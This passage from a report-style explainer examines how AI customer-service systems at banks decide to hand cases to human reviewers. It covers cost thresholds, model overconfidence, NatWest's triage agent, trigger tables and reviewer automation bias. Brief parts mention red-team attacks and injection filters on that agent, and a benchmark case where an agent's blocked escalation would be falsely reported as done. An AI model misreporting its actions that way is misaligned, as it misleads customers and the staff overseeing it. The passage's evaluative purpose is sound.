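
*e* × £200 > £5, which means *e* > £5 ÷ £200 = 2.5%

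| Chance of error | Expected cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £2 | £5 | Answer |
| 2.5% | £5 | £5 | No difference |
| 6% | £12 | £5 | Escalate |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the general rule that a system should escalate when its probability of being correct falls below 1 − (cost of a person's time ÷ cost of an error), which here is 97.5%. The proof assumes that the system's estimate of this probability is correct, that the firm knows both costs, and that escalating costs nothing beyond the person's time.

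The last assumption overestimates staff accuracy. If staff get 2% of these cases wrong, escalating a case costs £5 plus an expected £4 in errors, so the threshold rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. The threshold also has to vary by subject. Ignoring staff errors, if a wrong answer about a disputed payment costs £2,000, the system should escalate once the chance of error reaches 0.25%. Spending £5 to escalate a question about branch opening times is never worthwhile if a wrong answer costs £2.

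Overconfidence makes the rule fail because the system can only compare its *estimated* chance of error with the threshold. Suppose it overestimates its accuracy by five percentage points. When the true chance of error is 6%, it estimates 1% and answers instead of escalating. Over 1,000 such conversations it would give 60 wrong answers, which would cost £12,000, while escalating all 1,000 would have cost £5,000.

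DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that the cost grows with the bias. A bias towards answering is riskier, because a wrong answer costs £195 more than escalating would have, while an unneeded escalation wastes at most £5. Even a small bias matters because the bank's threshold for escalating is only 2.5 percentage points below certainty.

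### How well do models apply the rule?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on five tasks drawn from records of human decisions:

- whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking;
- whether a lender would approve a loan;
- whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic;
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher;
- which group a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

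Each of these tasks is a choice between two answers rather than a customer service conversation, so there is no customer to ask for a person or lose patience. The results show how models weigh accuracy against cost. They don't measure how many escalations a bank's chatbot would miss. The main results also leave out the crash dilemmas, where models escalated at least 68% of the time regardless of the information they had.

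In each test, the model made a prediction, then received that prediction back and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about how accurate such a prediction would be, such as the share of applicants with a high credit score who had received loans. By varying the hint, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
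|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model tended to escalate even when the hint suggested its answer was almost certainly right. None of these defaults is wrong, because the prompts didn't specify how bad a wrong answer would be compared with an escalation. But a firm that relied on the model's judgement and replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing its policy. Model size did not consistently predict how readily a model escalated, since the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model escalated more readily.

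To measure overconfidence, the researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). Some of the worst errors did not show up in the averages. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low in one set of loan cases and 27 points too high in one set of Wikipedia comments. A bank that checks only average confidence could miss serious overconfidence about disputed payments.

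The researchers then tried to correct two of the models with prompts. They stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75% accuracy, and they also gave the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
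| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The combination worked best for both models, although GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences are weak evidence. The four-to-one cost ratio is much lower than the bank's forty-to-one.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. The model then made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases on every task, including the film task, which was not used in training. The cost ratios ranged from two to fifty.

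But when the researchers removed the hint, accuracy fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. Training had taught the model to do the calculation but not to tell when it was likely to be wrong. It invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. At the four-to-one ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

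Customer service messages don't come with reliable accuracy figures, but a bank could estimate the accuracy of answers to each type of question by having people check a sample. It could then make the comparison with ordinary code instead of training a model to do it.

### Why legal triggers come first

The cost rule measures only the risk of a wrong answer, so it misses legal duties that apply however good the answer is. If a customer with a right to human intervention asks for it and the chance of error is zero, a system following the rule will answer anyway, whatever cost the firm assigns to an error. The code therefore has to check for legal triggers before it compares costs, and hand over to a person if it finds one, however confident the model is.

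The same arithmetic still helps to recognise a trigger. Suppose the bank's policy sends disputed payments to staff, a missed dispute costs £200, and a person can check a message for £5. The system should then pass on any message with more than a 2.5% chance of containing a dispute. Of the messages with exactly a 2.5% chance, 39 in 40 would not contain one. A cheaper first step is for the system to ask the customer, "Are you saying you didn't make this payment?"

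Firms can also write rules that prevent escalation. Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced that Fin now follows such rules more reliably. A rule against escalating questions about card payments would save staff time on routine queries, but it could also keep a disputed card payment with the AI system. Unless legal triggers for escalation take priority over such rules, following the rules more reliably will leave more of these disputes unescalated.

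### NatWest's triage agent

NatWest's system for fraud, scams and disputes separates the conversation with the customer from the decision to hand it over to a person. Atreya and colleagues used commercial language models, without retraining them, to build the agent that questions customers. The agent's prompt contains its role, standards of behaviour, an order for its questions, a list of prohibitions and the bank's own policies. The bank can therefore change how the agent behaves by editing the prompt.

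A separate handoff agent, which the bank calls a digression agent, checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to leave. This addresses the weakness in the telecoms example, where the model working through the diagnostic steps also decided whether to stop. The handoff agent can still misread a customer, because it is also a language model.

Both agents have guardrails, which filter messages. The input filters block harmful or manipulative content, requests for unauthorised products, questions about internal processes, and messages that aren't in English. They detected hate speech and attempts to plant malicious instructions with over 98% accuracy. The output filters check the agents' replies, and they identified invented content with over 95% accuracy. Testers attacked the system with fabricated chat histories and computer code. The team fixed the faults these attacks exposed,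 then repeated the attacks.

A filter can cause a missed escalation if it blocks a message that should have reached a person. A question such as "Why didn't your fraud checks stop this?" is partly about internal processes and may also be a complaint. The team tested the filters on harmless messages as well as attacks. It reports that the filters let relevant accusations through, but doesn't say how often they blocked legitimate messages.

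NatWest had no labelled chat logs to test the agent on, so the team created simulated customers it calls "digital twins". Each is a language model that plays a customer from a past case, using the transcript of a phone call and details of the transaction. The team ran about 3,000 cases and compared the agent's classifications with those of the bank's old automated phone menu.

| Model behind the agent | Gain in classification accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
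|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | +20.0% | 16.0 to 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +21.3% | 17.5 to 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | +27.7% | 26.5 to 33.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +28.4% | 24.8 to 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (preliminary) | +30.6% | 27.1 to 33.9 |

Every model beat the phone menu, but Atreya and colleagues don't give the menu's accuracy or say whether the gains are in percentage points. If the menu was right half the time, a 30.6% gain could mean an accuracy of either 65.3% or 80.6%. At 65.3%, about a third of cases would still go to the wrong team, and those customers would reach a person, but perhaps too late to recover their money.

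When the bank's experts played the customers, the average gain was 16.0%, lower than any model's gain with simulated customers. The experts may have tested different cases or earlier versions of the agent, but simulated customers also tend to be easier to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that an AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of customer service tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered names, email addresses and order numbers, cooperated when the agent made mistakes, and never became truly frustrated.

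Simulated customers can bias results in either direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated shoppers made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. NatWest's use of real transcripts should help, and the team says its simulated customers sounded like real ones, but it gives no figures to support this.

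The experts also rated conversations by answering yes-or-no questions, and the team compared their answers with GPT-4.1's. The experts and GPT-4.1 agreed 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the quality of the closing summary, though the paper's conclusion gives the lower figure as 76%. On empathy and frustration they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both answered by tossing coins. The bank can reasonably use automated ratings to look for factual errors, but not to find frustrated customers who should have reached a person. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases.

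### What the 90% handoff figure measures

Atreya and colleagues tested the handoff agent on prepared trigger phrases, and its precision and recall were above 90%. They conclude that the agent minimises unnecessary and missed escalations, but the result shows only that it recognises most of the triggers they thought to test. The paper describes the agent as deployed but reports no results from live chats.

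Precision depends on how common triggers are. Suppose a test contains 100 phrases that require a handoff and 100 that don't, and the agent gets 90 of each right. Its precision and recall are both 90%. At the same error rates, an agent serving 10,000 customers, of whom 200 need a handoff, would correctly hand off 180 of them but also hand off 980 of the other 9,800, so its precision would fall to about 16%. NatWest's test may have had a different balance, but the paper doesn't give the number or mix of phrases.

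Recall can fall too, because customers don't word their messages like test phrases. "I want to stop this chat" is easy to recognise. It is harder to recognise that a customer who writes "sorry, I'm slow with this, my husband always did the banking" may be recently bereaved and need a specialist, because she hasn't said so directly.

Suppose 60% of the customers who need a handoff use wording like the test phrases, and the agent recognises 90% of them. If it recognises only half of the others, its overall recall is 74%, so it misses about a quarter of the customers who need a person. These proportions are invented, and NatWest's real recall could be higher or lower.

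## How is a review procedure matched to the routing logic?

A firm can match its review procedure to the routing logic by basing both on one table of triggers. Engineers build the routing logic from the table, and managers use it to write the reviewers' instructions. If the table requires disputed payments to reach a disputes team within an hour, the software has to recognise disputed payments, and the team needs staff who expect them and can act on them.

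Each row defines one trigger and lists what detects it, the team that receives the case, the reviewer's authority, the time limit, the record sent with the case, and the messages the firm uses to test the trigger.

### One row in full

Suppose a customer of a US bank selects a $240 debit card payment in the bank's app and types, "I didn't make this payment." Regulation E doesn't require her to use the word "dispute". This bank accepts error reports by chat, so her message starts the ten business days it has to investigate. The entries below are invented, except for the legal deadline.

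| Entry | Disputed payment |
|---|---|
| Definition | The customer says, in any words, that neither she nor anyone she authorised made a payment that has left her account |
| Detection | A "report this payment" button, a list of common phrases, and a classifier that scores every message; if the meaning is unclear, the system asks, "Are you saying you didn't make this payment?" |
| Receiving team | Payment disputes |
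| Reviewer's authority | Block the card, open the dispute, and give provisional credit of up to $1,000; a team leader approves larger sums |
| Time limit | Open the case within one hour; decide it or give provisional credit by the eighth business day (the legal limit is the tenth) |
| Record passed on | The customer's exact words and when she sent them, the payment reference, whether she has proved her identity, her answers to any questions, and anything the system promised her |
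| Test cases | The messages in the next table |

The test cases should include messages that look alike but need different treatment:

| Message | Correct result |
|---|---|
| "I didn't make this payment." (sent while viewing a completed payment) | Escalate |
| "That $240 wasn't me." | Escalate |
| "Who are these people and why do they have my money?" | Ask the question |
| "I don't dispute the charge, I just need a receipt." | Answer |
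| "I didn't make this payment. Will I get a late fee?" | Use the row for missed bills |

The last customer opens with the same sentence as the first, but she means that she forgot to pay a bill. A phrase list would send her to the disputes team. To tell the two apart, the system needs the rest of the message or the page the customer was viewing.

The bank also has to decide what happens if a customer never answers the clarifying question. If she meant to dispute the payment and the case stays with the AI system, the bank will have missed an escalation. For this row, the bank could send the case to the disputes team if she hasn't answered after a day.

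The time limit runs from the customer's message because the legal period starts then. If the disputes team's software counts from when the team receives a case, a dispute that spent six business days with the AI system will look new, although only four of the ten business days remain.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for recording work that people and AI systems share. In one of its invented examples, a caller reporting a collision to a British motor insurer mentions driving to a parent's funeral, and the software flags the bereavement. The case must then reach a senior handler within four hours, whatever the size of the claim. The log records when the flag was raised and when the handler made a decision, so the insurer can calculate the delay and find late escalations.

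The record passed on should also include facts that count against an escalation. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) tests groups of AI agents that pass cases to one another. In one simulated case, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, meaning someone in a prominent public position whom banks check more closely. The customer's date of birth and nationality show that they are different people, so the case should not be escalated. When the agents lost those details in a handoff, the deciding agent escalated the case. A disputes team could waste time in the same way if the record left out a customer's remark that her husband also uses the card.

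### One definition of an escalation

The table won't work if engineers and reviewers count different things as escalations. Suppose that in 1,000 of the invented bank's 8,000 monthly escalations, the chatbot only gives out a phone number, and that all 1,000 cases warrant escalation. Another 2,000 cases that warrant escalation stay with the AI system.

The engineers count the phone numbers and calculate a recall of 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 75%. The reviewers received only 5,000 of the 8,000 warranted cases, so they calculate 62.5%. The reviewers are right under the definition in *SCOPE*, which doesn't count phone numbers.

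*SCOPE* also separates whether a conversation warranted an escalation from whether one happened, which a single verdict would combine. It first gives a small language model the whole written policy as one question and tests the model on conversations that people have labelled. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then looks for the cause of each mistake and can reword the question, split it into simpler ones, or move part of it into ordinary code.

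The larger model also writes new conversations meant to expose gaps between the program and the policy. Each is added to the training set only if a "teacher" model, which applies the full policy, independently assigns the intended label. The cycle ends when the program gets 98% of the training conversations right, or after eight rounds.

One version of the escalation program asks the small model two questions:

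- Looking at the whole conversation, has the customer raised the same unresolved request at least three times?
- Looking only at the agent's last reply, does it connect the customer with a person?

Code compares the answers on whether a conversation needed escalation and whether the agent escalated it. If they match, the agent acted correctly. A yes followed by a no is a missed escalation, and a no followed by a yes is an unneeded one. The 286 test conversations consisted of 69 missed escalations, 70 unneeded escalations, 74 correct escalations, and 73 conversations that rightly stayed with the agent.

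The table shows how often each method correctly judged the agent's conduct. AFlow, a rival method, also searches for a program made of several model calls.

| Model answering the questions | Whole policy at once | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

AFlow did better than SCOPE with two of the three models, but its programs could let the model reason before answering, while SCOPE's allowed only a label. The results therefore support breaking a policy into steps more than they support SCOPE in particular. Accuracy on this task was also about the same with the invented conversations (81.5%) as without them (81.6%).

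The approach is cheap enough to run on every conversation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 91% using a program built for GPT-5.4-nano, while GPT-5.5 scored 89% with the whole policy. DeepSeek's estimated cost was about one forty-sixth that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A bank would still need to know which mistakes remain. An accuracy of 95% means about 14 errors in 286 conversations. If all 14 were among the 69 missed escalations, the program would overlook a fifth of them. The test also covered only one trigger, repeated requests, and the conversations didn't come from a regulated firm.

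One failure during development shows how people can read the same rule differently. A customer asks for a refund because her blender hasn't arrived. She asks again, reporting that the tracking page shows somebody signed for it, and asks a third time after checking with everyone at her address. The policy required escalation after three repeats, not counting any message with new information that "changes the situation". Under the correct label, the signature was such a change, so she hadn't reached three repeats and no escalation was due. The program counted all three messages because she still wanted the same refund, and reported a missed escalation.

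An engineer and a reviewer could disagree in this way while reading the same policy. Adding the blender conversation to the row as a test case would resolve the disagreement.

Reported transfers that never happened can also distort the count. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the agent tries to escalate a ticket by raising its priority, adding a note and posting a notice to colleagues. The software blocks all three steps, so a report that the agent escalated the ticket is wrong.

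The program from *SCOPE* checks only the reply, so it could accept a false promise that a person will contact the customer. It is safer to count a case as escalated only when it appears in the receiving team's queue, which engineers and reviewers can both check.

The definition should also state what the system must try before it hands over. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns a written service policy into a checklist for an independent reviewer. For each type of problem, the checklist gives the steps an agent must try before a handoff. Requiring such steps makes sense for a faulty phone, but with a disputed payment it would lead the reviewer to mark an immediate, correct handoff as a mistake. The row for disputed payments should therefore say that no troubleshooting is required.

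### How many reviewers does the table need?

The time limits are realistic only if the receiving teams have enough staff. Suppose each of the invented bank's 8,000 monthly escalations takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has 110 working hours a month:

8,000 × 12 ÷ 60 = 1,600 hours

1,600 ÷ 110 = 14.5, so the bank needs 15 reviewers.

If a new model raises escalations to 12,000, the work takes 2,400 hours and the bank needs 22 reviewers.

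Suppose the bank keeps 15 reviewers. They can finish 8,250 cases a month, so 3,750 are still waiting when the month ends. In a month of 21 working days, clearing that backlog takes about nine and a half days. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, they will reach a dispute that joins the queue at the end of the month with half a day left before the legal deadline. Disputes that arrive a few days later will miss it. The routing logic worked correctly, but the bank didn't hire enough people to review the escalations on time.

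Putting the most urgent cases first would protect the disputes, at the expense of customers with less urgent problems. It wouldn't shrink the backlog.

A rise in escalations can still be an improvement. If the old model missed 2,000 warranted cases a month, the extra 4,000 escalations might include all of them:

| Invented bank, one month | Old model | New model catches all missed cases | New model catches none |
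|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 8,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Warranted and escalated | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Precision | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Recall | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Reviewers needed | 15 | 22 | 22 |

In the middle column, the 800 extra hours come to 24 minutes for each customer the old model would have missed. In the right-hand column, the bank hires seven more people without helping any more of those customers. The total number of escalations is the same in both, so reviewers have to record whether each escalation was warranted to distinguish the two scenarios.

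Even in a normal month, 15 reviewers would be busy 97% of the time, leaving 50 hours between them for training and for checking conversations that nobody escalated. A busy Monday would create a queue. Cases from some triggers also take longer to review. If 1,000 of the 8,000 cases were disputes that took 25 minutes each, the bank would need 17 reviewers.

### Change control

A bank can change which cases it escalates by replacing the model, editing a prompt, moving a threshold, rewriting the policy or giving reviewers new instructions. To trace the cause of a change, it should record the version of all five under one release number and attach that number to every case. Otherwise a reviewer may use this month's instructions to judge a decision that was correct under last month's policy.

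Shahid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented wealth-management firm. Each adviser's approval of an AI-drafted recommendation records which version of the advice rules was in force. When a regulator asks about advice given years earlier, the firm can group the approvals by version instead of guessing which rules applied.

Before a release, the bank can replay past conversations through the new version and compare its decisions with the correct ones. For each row, it should count how many decisions became correct and how many became wrong. Suppose the old version escalated 900 of 1,000 warranted cases and the new one escalates 910. The new version may have gained 50 cases and lost 40, and all 40 could be disputed payments.

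The bank also needs to include past cases that the old version missed, such as those discovered when a customer complained. If the bank takes cases only from its reviewers' files, the old version will have escalated every one, so the new version can't do better on them.

A row also needs many test cases. A version that misses 9.5% of disputed payments has a 5% chance of passing all 30 tests if there are only 30. With 300 tests, a version would have to miss only 1% to have the same chance of passing them all.

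Replay cannot show how a conversation with the new version would develop, because the stored conversation contains the old system's replies. If the new version would have asked a different question, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits. The bank therefore also needs to try the new version on live messages.

Shahid and colleagues describe three modes. In shadow mode, the firm records the new version's output but doesn't send it to customers. In trial mode, customers can receive the output and people review every result. In production, the firm's policy determines what people review.

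With shadow mode, the invented bank would have seen the rise to 12,000 escalations while it still had time to hire. Trial mode takes far more work. Reviewing all 100,000 monthly conversations at 12 minutes each would take 182 reviewers, though limiting the trial to 1% of conversations would reduce that to two.

The draft standard lets each firm decide when a version is ready for the next mode. Its sample rules require a minimum number of cases, no critical incidents or policy violations, and a person's approval. Under these rules, a version also cannot advance if reviewers change or reject its output too often, or if the share of cases it declines to decide and hands off is outside an expected range. An unexplained fall in that share would hold back a release, as would an unexplained rise.

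After release, reviewers' corrections can show which part of a row needs to change. If reviewers keep asking a team leader to approve credits of $1,100, the authority limit may be too low. If they keep asking customers to repeat themselves, the record is missing information. If they often find that no dispute exists, the definition or the detector may be too broad.

The draft standard has reviewers save the original output, their changes and their reasons. They can also mark whether they reworded a decision or replaced it. Frequent rewording suggests the system makes sound decisions but explains them badly, while frequent replacement suggests the decisions themselves are poor.

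Shahid and colleagues warn against assuming these corrections are right, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. At T-Tech, annotators attributed more than a third of rejections to personal preference or optional steps. A second person should therefore confirm a correction before it changes a trigger.

Corrections also come only from cases that reached a reviewer. If the bank adjusts its triggers using only the reviewer's corrections, it will keep removing unneeded escalations without learning which needed ones it is missing. Over several releases, the triggers will become too narrow. To balance the corrections, the bank has to include missed cases from the conversations that the AI system handled alone.

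### What have firms and supervisors published?

Few published procedures are this detailed. The insurer and the wealth manager in the draft standard are invented, and SCOPE's escalation policy is based on a research benchmark. Singapore's recent official guidance consists mainly of principles.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management among the controls MAS expects. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect on 7 October 2028.

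Some of the guidelines would support a shared trigger table. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must keep an inventory of their AI systems, including their approved uses and the people accountable for them. A bank also remains accountable for a chatbot that another company built, so it cannot leave change control to the supplier.

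Simpler policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, such as when staff use AI to proofread emails. A chatbot that receives payment disputes probably wouldn't fit that category.

According to Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm network, the Association of Banks in Singapore released a handbook on guardrails for generative AI in March 2026, four days after the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released a toolkit on managing AI risk. Each bank would still have to write its own table of triggers, receiving teams and time limits, because these depend on its products and policies. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents.

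## How reliably do people catch wrong AI answers?

A reviewer can receive the right case on time and still approve a wrong answer. She may defer to the AI system, stop expecting errors after a long run of correct drafts, or lack the time or information to check. No bank or insurer appears to have published how many wrong drafts its staff approve. The most useful figures come from medicine, image labelling and an FCA experiment. In the FCA experiment, 92% of people caught one kind of error, but only 51% caught another.

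### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, distinguishes two errors it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by sending a draft that quotes the wrong fee. In an error of omission, they miss a problem the system didn't flag, such as a bounced rent payment that the draft ignores.

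*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, credits Dratsch and colleagues with the clearest experimental estimate. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
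|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Each gap is measured against cases with correct suggestions, not against unaided reading, so part of it may be due to the help that correct suggestions gave.

Other research is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and had an incentive to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise doesn't guarantee protection against automation bias. Bank reviewers' knowledge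 of their products should help, but paying them by the number of drafts they clear gives them the same incentive to rush as the crowdworkers.

Evidence about people checking language-model drafts at work comes mainly from hospitals, where staff don't approve every draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a utilisation rate of 19.4% in the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York.

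These figures, like T-Tech's acceptance rate of about half, measure how often staff use drafts, not how many wrong drafts they approve. A clinician could reword every draft and still leave a wrong dose in several of them.

### Do explanations help?

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the FCA. They asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five decisions on invented credit applications. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for each correct judgement. Three of the decisions were wrong:

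- **Wrong data:** the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed she didn't have.
- **Overreliance on one fact:** it rejected an applicant because of past debt collection and ignored her £180,000 income.
- **An ignored fact:** it never considered an applicant's £280,000 income.

The researchers showed each participant the applicant's profile and one of four explanations, assigned at random. The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used. The other three listed only the data the algorithm had used and showed how much each item mattered. The table shows the share of participants who challenged each wrong decision. The figures in the lower rows are the top row's figures plus the reported differences, so they could be off by a percentage point.

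| Explanation | Wrong data | Overreliance | Ignored fact | Confident they could challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Facts used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The same, plus data sources and averages | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked became more confident, but caught fewer of the errors that required judgement. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made errors harder to spot, or may have led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense.

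The participants were acting as consumers, not trained reviewers, and the algorithm was a simple decision tree, so a bank shouldn't expect the same percentages. But its reviewers will probably also miss omissions more often than false statements. They can catch a wrong date by comparing the draft with the account, but if a draft correctly explains how to dispute a £240 payment and ignores the bounced rent payment, every sentence they check will be true.

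It would therefore make sense for the review screen to show the customer's full message and recent account events, including those the AI system didn't use. A summary of the system's reasoning could do more harm than good.

### When errors are rare

Three of the five decisions in the FCA experiment were wrong, but reviewers at a bank would see far fewer errors. At the 0.7% critical-error rate in T-Tech's referral service, they would see about one critical error in every 143 stretches of conversation.

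People tend to miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this with people labelling images. As targets became rarer, participants missed a larger share and raised fewer false alarms, as in earlier experiments by Horowitz and by Wolfe and colleagues. In one condition, where 10% of the images contained a target, individual participants missed more than half of the targets on average.

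Reading a reply differs from scanning an image, so the size of the effect may differ too. If it applies at all, though, reviewers will become less reliable as the AI system improves. Suppose a bank's staff approve 10,000 drafts a month:

| Invented bank | Wrong drafts | Share caught | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Better model | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The better model makes one-fifth as many errors, but customers still receive half as many wrong answers as before, because reviewers now catch only 50% of the errors instead of 80%. A bank that assumed its reviewers would still catch 80% would expect to send customers 20 wrong answers, when it would actually send 50.

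### Too little time to check

A reviewer with a target of 30 drafts an hour has two minutes for each. If comparing a draft with the account and the fee list takes three minutes, she must skip part of the check to meet the target, and the log will still record an approval.

Poorly chosen drafts also take up time. The New York health system added to its staff's review burden by generating drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. Errors can slow people down too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research based on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

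Two similarly accurate AI systems can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. Across 100,000 conversations, the first system would need 9,600 more reviews. If reviewers miss errors, both systems need more review than these percentages indicate to reach the same reliability.

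### Approving a draft or answering first

A reviewer who starts with a finished draft tends to look for faults in it, and may never ask what she would have told the customer. If she decides on her own answer before seeing the draft, the draft cannot influence her initial view. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found it reduces overreliance on AI advice. It also reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a question about fees, a link to the right line of the fee list is therefore more promising than a paragraph defending the draft.

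Answering first takes longer. Suppose a bank's staff check 8,000 drafts a month, with two minutes for a simple approval and five for answering first. With 110 working hours per reviewer:

| Method | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every draft | 267 | 3 |
| Answer first on every case | 667 | 7 |
| Answer first on 1,000 disputes, approve the rest | 317 | 3 |

Using the slower method only for disputes adds 50 hours but doesn't require an extra reviewer. The reviewer also doesn't have to write a full reply. For the customer with the £240 payment, she could note "open a dispute, ask about the rent" before opening the draft. If the draft doesn't mention the rent, she has a written reminder that it should.

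None of that research tested staff who approve customer service replies, so a bank would have to find out whether the extra minutes are worthwhile.

### Which other remedies have evidence?

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | They measure how many errors reviewers catch; whether they also improve reviewing is less clear |
| Double review | Combining judgements usually helped in image labelling, but not when most individuals missed the target |
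| Required reasons | FCA participants chose a reason after every decision and still missed many errors, but there was no group without reasons to compare them with |
| Rotation and hourly limits | None of the experiments described here tested them |

A bank can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting drafts with known errors among the ordinary ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer this way, so its results don't directly measure how well people catch errors, but a bank could use the same method with its staff. Each draft summarised company accounts and contained either no error or one wrong figure, such as a figure from another company or one with two digits swapped. Software counted how often the reviewer looked up the original accounts, as a measure of how much it checked.

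To test its reviewers, a bank could plant errors in AI answers, such as an old fee, a wrong deadline or another product's terms. It should also include omissions, such as a reply that ignores a customer's bounced rent payment, because a test made up only of wrong numbers would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

The test needs many planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If they catch 320 out of 400, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. But if planted errors make up a large share of the drafts, errors are no longer rare, and reviewers may catch more than they would on a normal day. The bank should use past conversations or have software block the planted drafts, so that missed errors never reach customers. It will also need the catch rate later to correct its estimate of missed escalations for reviewers'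 mistakes.

A bank could use the same method to test the untried remedies. It could plant similar errors early and late in a shift, or give reviewers different hourly limits, and compare the catch rates.

**Double review.** If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only a quarter. In practice, they are likely to miss the same ones. Suppose half of the errors are obvious, and each reviewer misses 10% of those. The other half are omissions, and each reviewer misses 90% of them. Each still misses half of all errors, but together they miss:

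(0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 2 = 41%

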